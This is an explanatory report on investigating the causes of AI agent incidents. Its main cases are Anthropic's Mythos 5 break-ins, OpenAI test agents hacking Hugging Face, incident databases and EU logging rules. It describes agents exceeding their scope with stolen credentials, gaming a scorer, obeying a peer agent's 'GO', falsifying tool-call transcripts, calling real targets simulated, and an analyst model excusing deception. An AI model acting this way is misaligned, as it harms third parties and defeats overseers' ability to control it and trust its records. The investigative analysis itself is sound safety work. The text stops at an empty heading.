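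Of the seven, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested for alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Replays can't easily settle this, because a model that judges a replay to be simulated is correct. In Anthropic's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and in every one of those runs it had written that at least part of the situation was fake.

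UK AISI's researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right after these incidents, in which models said the real internet was a simulation. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and treats the alignment failure as a further contribution to examine separately. Under that approach, neither cause diminishes the other, and an investigator doesn't have to decide which one an incident is "closer to".

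### Milder cases and the missing outside review

In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from tests and from its staff's use of Claude. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents.

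PyTorchKR, a Korean developer forum, summarises the post in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). According to this summary, the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping. This is close to what it had called recklessness in September, so the milder form can evidently occur without an instruction to attack something. Anthropic again thought clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

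Nearly everything known about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, which might have reasons to prefer either explanation. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four, with access to other transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings on them by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate and lighter piece of work. It is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

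## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: all three causes and damaged evidence

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faults in the test environment, messages between agents and the models' choices all contributed. The causes are unusually hard to separate because the agents falsified parts of their transcripts and OpenAI has locked away the main model involved.

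Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' conduct for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two accounts are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

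### How the attack developed

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified software vulnerability to retrieve a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted. On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

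Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified vulnerabilities. But they had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject such flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

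Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI then contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found, among the agents' files, credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. This evidence shows who carried out the attack independently of the agents' transcripts.

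### Faults in the test environment

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited with the specified vulnerability. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Both figures could be right, because an agent might get the flag without using the specified vulnerability, and OpenAI's scorer would accept it.

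The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent on a hard task has longer to explore its surroundings. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Still, the agent that founded the main board did so after concluding that its own task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas.

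These agents could come into contact because Artifactory did not separate the activity of different users. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory that were unknown at the time. OpenAI, like Anthropic in its tests, had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. It also ran the test without its usual system prompts or the monitors that read chains of thought.

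OpenAI later tested those safeguards in a new evaluation, where its production scaffold and system prompt cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, so the result may not apply to the one that led the attack. The company also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate could be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this same incident.

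People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the messages. An aviation investigator would treat these decisions as causes, but they do not fit well into a division between attack, model and scaffold.

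### Messages from other agents

Some of the agents' messages to each other worked much like prompt injections, although no outsider is known to have planted text for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused because its task did not cover outside infrastructure. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it.

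Some agents acted as managers. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15 to 50 per cent. Recruiters also pressed other agents to risk their own tasks in experiments for the group, and some agreed.

However, direct orders were probably not the main reason agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

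| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the labels cover only what the agents wrote. If the labels are roughly right, the board influenced agents mainly by giving them credentials, working methods and the idea that Hugging Face was worth attacking. An investigator who searched the messages only for commands would therefore underestimate the board's effect.

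Treating the messages as a cause separate from the models is also misleading, because agents wrote them, and one agent's bad choice became another agent's input. Removing a message from an agent's prompt could show how much it affected that agent, but wouldn't explain why another agent wrote it.

Training may explain why agents trusted one another so readily. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool for delegating work, and believes the agents' use of improvised channels grew out of this training. An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the same training may have led agents to accept assignments from the board, but the investigators had no mandate to examine this.

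### What the agents knew

Unlike Mythos 5, OpenAI's agents did not generally excuse their attacks by calling the targets simulated. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. They found many such signs, and no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

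That agent gave a fault in the test and the influence of other agents as its reasons, but the agent itself judged those reasons good enough to act on. Under Shah and colleagues' distinction, this is misalignment rather than an honest mistake, because the agent knew its developer did not intend the act.

A few agents refused, so the messages did not compel every agent that read them. One noted that others were taking over Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, although the agents involved were already using a hacked machine. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

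Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. These agents were a selected group, so the figure doesn't measure the model's general willingness to attack strangers. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were only 6 per cent of them, and most of the rest may never have found it.

The public numbers don't allow a fair comparison between models either. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. Redwood Research attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Neither report gives the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched, so Sol agents may have been less likely to attack, or there may have been fewer of them.

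### How the two reports weigh the causes

OpenAI attributes the misaligned behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Wijk and colleagues describe a sequence of events and do not rank the causes. In their account, impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to Artifactory, where they found one another. OpenAI asked them to consider whether the benchmark had contributed. This was the only one of their seven questions that did not come from METR's earlier list.

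| Issue | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim of the attack | Finding solutions, according to the technical report | Learning how the scorer worked |
| Other agents' messages | Agents adopted one another's goals | Agents may have taken requests as instructions, and often wanted to help |
| Training | Rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing | Outside their scope |
| Missing safeguards | Would have flagged the behaviour | Outside their scope |
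| Falsified records | No effect on the logs its graders or monitors see | False tool calls in at least 96 transcripts |

How the attack could have been prevented depends on the agents' aim, which is disputed. If they wanted solutions, better protection for the answers might have helped. If they wanted to understand the scorer, their false belief about it was a cause too. An agent that knew how OpenAI's scorer worked could have submitted its flag and finished before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's shorter account is closer to Wijk and colleagues' view here, since it says that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack after they had the flag.

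OpenAI says more about training than the outside investigators do. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that sharing data through unauthorised channels rose sharply. Anthropic found no such rise when it searched Mythos 5's training, so OpenAI has stronger grounds for suspecting training. But the increases don't prove that rewards like that one caused the attack, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the data.

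The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes OpenAI for reflecting too little in its report on its decisions, safety culture and approach to alignment. The criticism is partly fair. OpenAI admits that early signals could have triggered a faster response and lists many repairs, but does not explain why staff let the June run continue.

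### An incomplete and altered record

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for 6 more. They concluded that the transcripts covered nearly all the relevant agents and a little over 90 per cent of their activity on the board. Most of the missing activity disappeared when an agent's container reset or its transcript ended early.

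OpenAI had selected these transcripts for signs of the message board or the attack. They are good evidence of what the participants did, but they include no comparison group. To measure the board's influence, an investigator would also need transcripts from agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board.

Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, so that the record shows a command or result that differs from what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board. More skilful falsification would also be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues found no intermediate attempts, which they think agents capable of hiding falsification completely would have left behind.

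The agents' tampering was aimed at fooling the scorer, and they did not appear to alter their chains of thought. These often described the tampering openly, which gave investigators a way to detect it. In this incident, the chain of thought is therefore in one respect more reliable than the record of actions, although it is usually less reliable.

OpenAI says that no tampering it observed reached the logs its graders or monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI does not say whether they do, and Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication. There is also some doubt about the copy of the message board, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, though the investigators saw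 no successful attempt to delete or edit messages.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. An agent's decision can be traced to a message only if the agent read the message first. The order of events within one transcript is usually clear, but comparing several agents requires a common clock. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the date. When they tested these estimates against about 139,000 known times, half were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method later spread did. They may have discovered the method independently, or the estimated times may be wrong.

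OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls, so they would have missed this under the original plan.

### An analyst that had taken part

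No team could have read that much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this reliance on AI could weaken their findings.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could check only in part. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

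In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first Sol agent had overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. It treated the board's approval as a kind of permission, the same error that agents made during the attack.

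This bias weakens some findings more than others. The finding that agents knew they were out of scope is fairly secure, because an overly charitable analyst is unlikely to invent evidence for it, and the investigators read many of the quotations themselves. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much less secure, because a charitable analyst could easily miss such attempts, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if Sol had lied.

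It would be useful to have a model from another developer read the transcripts too, although it might share some of Sol's weaknesses. Investigators also have no estimate of how much deception the analyst misses. They could get one by inserting known examples into copies of the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

### What can be concluded without a replay

Better isolation would have prevented the attack, because the agents reached both one another and the internet through Artifactory. The main message board was less essential, because agents had started another about five hours earlier and found several other ways to communicate. OpenAI had erased an older board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, and agents had a new one within about two days.

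OpenAI says that the research model had trained during the period when agents could use the older board and reach the internet. The earlier messages may therefore have influenced its training, which could explain why the tendency to communicate persisted after all of those messages were lost. If so, part of what looks like model error in July goes back to a scaffolding fault in May and June.

The evidence also supports the conclusion that the models chose to attack, in the sense that many agents recognised a reason to stop and carried on. It doesn't show how much each cause raised the chance of that choice. The transcripts don't show whether the agent that received the "GO" message would have resumed without it, or whether agents with solvable tasks would have joined at the same rate.

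Replays could answer such questions. An investigator could restore agents to the moment they found the board, then vary whether the task was solvable, whether the messages were visible and whether the agent could give up without penalty. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but OpenAI still holds the model in restricted storage and could in principle allow replays in a properly sealed environment.

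Even those replays would have a limit that Anthropic's did not, because replaying one agent keeps the other agents' messages fixed, and in July each agent's posts changed what the others did next. Investigators would have to rerun the whole group many times to learn whether it would have attacked without a particular coordinator. Sol is still available, so replaying its transcripts would be easier, but the results would apply directly only to the smaller share of the attack.

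### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had used more than a hundred. It also commented on several drafts, including on their emphasis and tone.

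A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praises the authors but calls these terms "extremely restrictive". The reader argues that OpenAI gets the good publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny, and that the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader asks for editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

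Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They took no payment apart from the free credit, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, say that the report notes anything important OpenAI removed, and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data than it first planned.

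The terms mainly left some causes without outside scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues could check what the agents did and wrote, but almost everything known about the training, the missing safeguards and the ignored warnings comes from OpenAI. The evidence for model error is therefore stronger partly because OpenAI let outsiders study that cause. Even so, the terms do not seem to have produced a flattering account of the models, since the independent report contains the most damaging evidence about the agents' choices.

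## What incident databases record about causes

Researchers and policymakers use public databases of AI incidents to learn which failures are common. Most entries are based on press reports and company announcements, which usually appear before anyone has investigated the cause in depth. Ezell and colleagues judged in 2025 that the existing databases did not systematically record the information needed to identify causes, and this is still largely true.

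### Three databases and their fields

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue with human editors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to compile entries from the news. MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organisation, runs AI Incident Sharing, which takes confidential reports.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MITRE AI Incident Sharing |
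|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Anyone | Nobody: software gathers news stories | Anyone, in confidence |
| What counts | Harm or near harm involving an AI system | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | Incidents affecting AI systems in use, mainly attacks |
| Fields on cause | Optional labels | None, though the summary may name a cause | Details of the attacker and the affected system |
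| Who fills them in | Outside annotators | Language models | The submitter |
| Revision | Editors add reports, with a visible history | Summary written once | No public record |

An entry in the AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims, but has no standard field for cause. Causes appear only if someone applies an optional classification scheme. Outside groups contribute and are responsible for these schemes, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*.

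The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme deals most directly with causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, an annotator marks each technical failure as "known" or "potential", attaches the passages that support the label, and can add an explanation. The scheme predates most agents, and its most common known failure, "generalization failure" (68 incidents), describes errors in image recognition and self-driving cars better than it describes an agent deleting a database.

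Another scheme, from MIT, records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment, so a model error and a scaffolding fault could receive identical labels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classified the harms in nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped.

The OECD compiles its incident database almost entirely automatically. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model then writes the summary and labels from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets. The OECD does not verify the stories. It generates the summary when it adds the entry and attaches further articles for only four days, so later articles are likely to end up under a separate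 event. Hazards can include laboratory findings. For example, the OECD entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* covers a model that cheated and blackmailed only in simulations.

MITRE's system concentrates on attacks. When it launched in September 2024, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) listed the information worth sharing as the affected AI components, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. An organisation that submits a report can join the group that receives the anonymised data (IT Brew, 2024). An incident in which an agent deletes a database with no attacker involved fits such a record poorly.

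*From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in mid-2025. The database's numbering had reached 1,629 by 8 August 2026. The same article reports about 330 new OECD entries a month in 2025, or 11 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives averages of both 10 and 30 a day without explaining the difference. Submissions to MITRE are confidential, but it publishes case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) counted 42 case studies in February 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new ones from a project that ended in April. Some of these may be among the 42.

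### Anthropic's break-ins in two databases

The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests show how these procedures affect the recorded cause. Anthropic first attributed them mainly to the test set-up, then gave the models' conduct much more weight in its revised account of 9 September 2026. The OECD has at least two entries for them, both from before the revision. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (30 July 2026) gives "a misconfiguration" as the cause, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (1 September 2026) attributes the same three break-ins to "misconfigured test environments".

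The second entry was probably incomplete from the start. It mentions a halt in training and changes to Anthropic's organisation, so it seems to draw on coverage of the company's announcement the day before. Anthropic blamed two alignment problems as well as poor operational security in that announcement, but the OECD's summary gives only the misconfiguration as a cause.

The entry shows no revision history, so a reader can't tell whether anyone has changed it since. Under the OECD's procedure, coverage of Anthropic's revision would probably have produced a new entry and left the old ones unchanged. SecurityWeek's headline, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, makes this more likely because it presents the revised report as news of another incident.

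The two OECD entries also have different labels. The first lists harm to human rights and reputation, and the second lists harm to property and reputation. The second also gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were attacking systems. Anyone counting entries would count one set of break-ins as two incidents caused by misconfiguration, with different kinds of harm.

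The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for each break-in. The description in *Incident 1627* (2026), which editors created on 7 August, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking across four runs after recognising that its target was probably real. It doesn't mention a misconfiguration. Anthropic's July report supplied the facts for both this entry and the OECD's, but a reader would blame the model after reading this one and the set-up after reading the OECD's.

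Editors later attached an abridged copy of Anthropic's September report to all four entries, and a history tool lets readers see changes. This is much better than the OECD's procedure, but the revised explanation is easy to miss. The September report is one of 16 attached to Incident 1627, most of them news stories about the July announcement, and no field marks it as replacing the company's earlier explanation. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026) accurately says that the internal research model stopped once it recognised a real host, but it ends there and omits the September finding that the model rarely stopped so soon when Anthropic replayed the same moment.

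### What counts by cause measure

A table of causes compiled from such entries partly records the first explanations given. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a model that "autonomously deleted" files, based on developers' complaints. Users gave the first account in that case, while the company did so in Anthropic's. Neither summary rests on an independent investigation, so the difference in source may explain why one points to the model and the other to the set-up.

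Some databases only admit incidents with a particular kind of cause. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, all chosen because the agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The list is useful for studying misalignment, but it can't show what share of failures misalignment causes. Similarly, ATLAS can't show what share attacks cause.

Even a broad collection of incidents reflects who publishes them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that prompt injection was the root cause of 41 per cent of 199 incidents, but most of those were researchers' demonstrations. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, only 2 were injections and 62 had no attacker. These figures suggest that ordinary failures currently do more harm than injections, though public reports seldom include the text the model received, so some of the 62 may have involved hidden injections.

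Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, show the same dependence in a catalogue of 487 records. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of these, and 24 per cent of those 336 involved actual harm. The figure rises to 31 per cent without the records from one security researcher's site, and to 40 per cent without those from the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using any of their counts to estimate how often agents fail.

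Press attention adds another distortion, because journalists are more likely to report a deleted company database than an agent that quietly gives wrong answers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also found that some themes took a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went, so an apparent rise in one cause may reflect a rise in journalists' interest.

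Dramatic stories can also be wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources. Of these records, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, date or model name, and 2 conflicted with their sources.

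The evidence needed to determine a failure's cause is usually confidential. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't report whether safeguards worked, and every record lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown". This makes scaffolding faults especially hard to count. The registry records these gaps so that users don't mistake missing information for evidence that a safeguard was absent.

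### How well coders agree

Some studies assign causes to incidents from public reports and then measure how consistently coders do so, often with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, two language models labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model relabelled the 72 real-world harms without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause for 55 of them, which gives a kappa of 0.70. The agreement is fairly good, but all the models worked from public reports, so they could agree on a cause that was wrong.

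Each incident gets one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. The label "unchecked authority" covers drastic actions taken without a confirmation step or limit, but it applies only when no other label fits. The 27 incidents with this label are therefore the minimum number in which such a safeguard was missing.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) let coders record secondary causes and reached a different result. It reports that 82 per cent of documented production failures involved several layers, such as the individual agent, its interactions with other agents and human supervision. The incidents at PocketOS and Hugging Face fit this pattern. But the coders' choices of secondary causes had an overlap of only 0.173, so another team might not reproduce the labels behind the 82 per cent figure.

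Coders agree more easily on an incident's harm than on its cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)* examined 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for types of harm but moderate for types of failure, where it fell below the usual threshold of 0.80, and the study treats its findings about failures as provisional. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement score, because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

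Engineers agreed much more closely in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services (2025)*, which sorted 156 production incidents into four kinds of technical failure. A second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The categories were few and concerned services that run models, so the engineers didn't have to decide why an agent chose a harmful act. Better records may also have helped. The comparison suggests that coders could agree more readily on scaffolding faults than on model errors, but it isn't a direct test.

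Researchers can also test a reported cause by rebuilding the incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recreated the Replit deletion in two versions, one where the agent's tests used the live database and one where they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions in the first version and in none of the 15 sessions in the second. This makes running tests on the live database a credible cause, but doesn't show that Replit's agent deleted the data that way.

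### Aviation's two systems

Aviation separates the collection of warnings from the investigation of accidents. In the United States, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, who describe errors and near misses in their own words. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and regulators offer people who report some protection from penalties. The system reveals hazards that might never reach the press, but, as Kumar and colleagues note, NASA says its reports can't show how often incidents happen.

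The NTSB has much stronger powers to investigate accidents. Its investigators can examine wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, interview witnesses and compel companies to hand over evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise, but the board determines the probable cause and any contributing factors. It can reconsider its findings when new evidence appears.

Near-miss reporting would suit agents well. When an agent tries to delete a production database and a permission blocks it, the event doesn't make the news, but it is evidence about both the model that made the attempt and the scaffold that stopped it. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a few companies build the leading models and an unusual incident can identify the company involved.

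Colter and colleagues compare MITRE's system to ASIAS, a programme that pools aviation safety data. ASIAS includes data from ordinary flights, so analysts can calculate incident rates. The equivalent for agents would be the number of tasks they carried out, including those where nothing went wrong. Anthropic gave such a figure in its first review, which reported the number of test runs it had searched.

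A voluntary database can't give investigators the access to evidence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an aircraft accident. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Unlike with an aircraft accident, they could rerun the model many times if someone had preserved it together with its scaffold. The law determines whether companies must report incidents.

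### A minimum record of cause

Five fields would let a database show how well supported each cause is. For the Mythos 5 break-in, they might look like this:

| Field | After the July report | After the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Mistaken internet access; unclear limits | The same, plus reckless and biased reasoning by the model |
| Confidence in each | High for internet access, moderate for the limits; model error judged minor | High for internet access and recklessness, moderate for the limits and biased reasoning |
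| Who made the attribution | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Evidence seen | Transcripts, including chains of thought | Also replays and readings of the model's activations |
| Revision history | First version, 30 July | Model error added on 9 September after replays |

Existing databases have parts of this record. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme separates known causes from potential ones, Kumar and colleagues mark unknowns, and the AI Incident Database keeps a history. The most useful additions would be fields for who attributed the failure and what evidence they saw. A link to a news story shows where an annotator read about a cause, but not whether the person who named it had a transcript or only a screenshot.

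For each possible cause, the record should also distinguish "ruled out" from "not examined". Suppose investigators checked for model error in 20 of 100 incidents and found it in 12. A database without this distinction would show model error in 12 per cent of incidents, although investigators found it in 60 per cent of those they checked. The 60 per cent might not apply to the other 80 incidents, because investigators may have checked only where they already suspected the model. Analysts should therefore publish both figures.

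More fields would mean more work for editors, and CSET's annotation project lasted only two years. Companies could reduce that work by filling in the five fields in their own incident reports. Editors would then mainly need to copy the entries, mark them as the company's view, and add a dated revision if the company or an outside investigator later reached a different conclusion.

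## What the law requires to be logged, reported and disclosed

The EU's AI Act and the laws on advanced AI in California and New York require some companies, mostly those that build the largest models or sell AI for sensitive uses, to report serious incidents. They do not yet require the maker of an ordinary office agent to keep the text its model read. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will make it riskier for a company to have no evidence when a customer brings a claim against it.

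### Logs under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not normally an agent that sorts mail or writes code. This requirement was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

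The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for faces, and the only input data on that list is data that produced a match. The maker of a hiring agent could therefore argue that tool names and times are enough, which is roughly what tracing tools record by default. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 12 more broadly and connects it with logs that let developers find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour. This interpretation fits the article's purpose better, since nobody can recognise an injection from a list of tool names, but the wording doesn't settle which interpretation is correct.

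Even a log with every input and output can miss part of a failure's cause. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight, which logs of system events don't capture. For example, no agent transcript would explain why OpenAI's staff let the June test run continue.

Providers, the companies that sell high-risk systems, must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a minimum of six months, unless another law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

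Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a six-month retention period may end before anyone notices a slow attack. Suppose a hiring agent reads a planted sentence on 10 January, stores it, and starts rejecting good candidates because of it on 20 September. The provider could have deleted the January log on 10 July. Investigators would find the false memory but not its source. A regulator could argue that an agent with long-term memory needs a longer retention period to suit its purpose, but the provider makes that judgment first.

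### Reports of serious incidents

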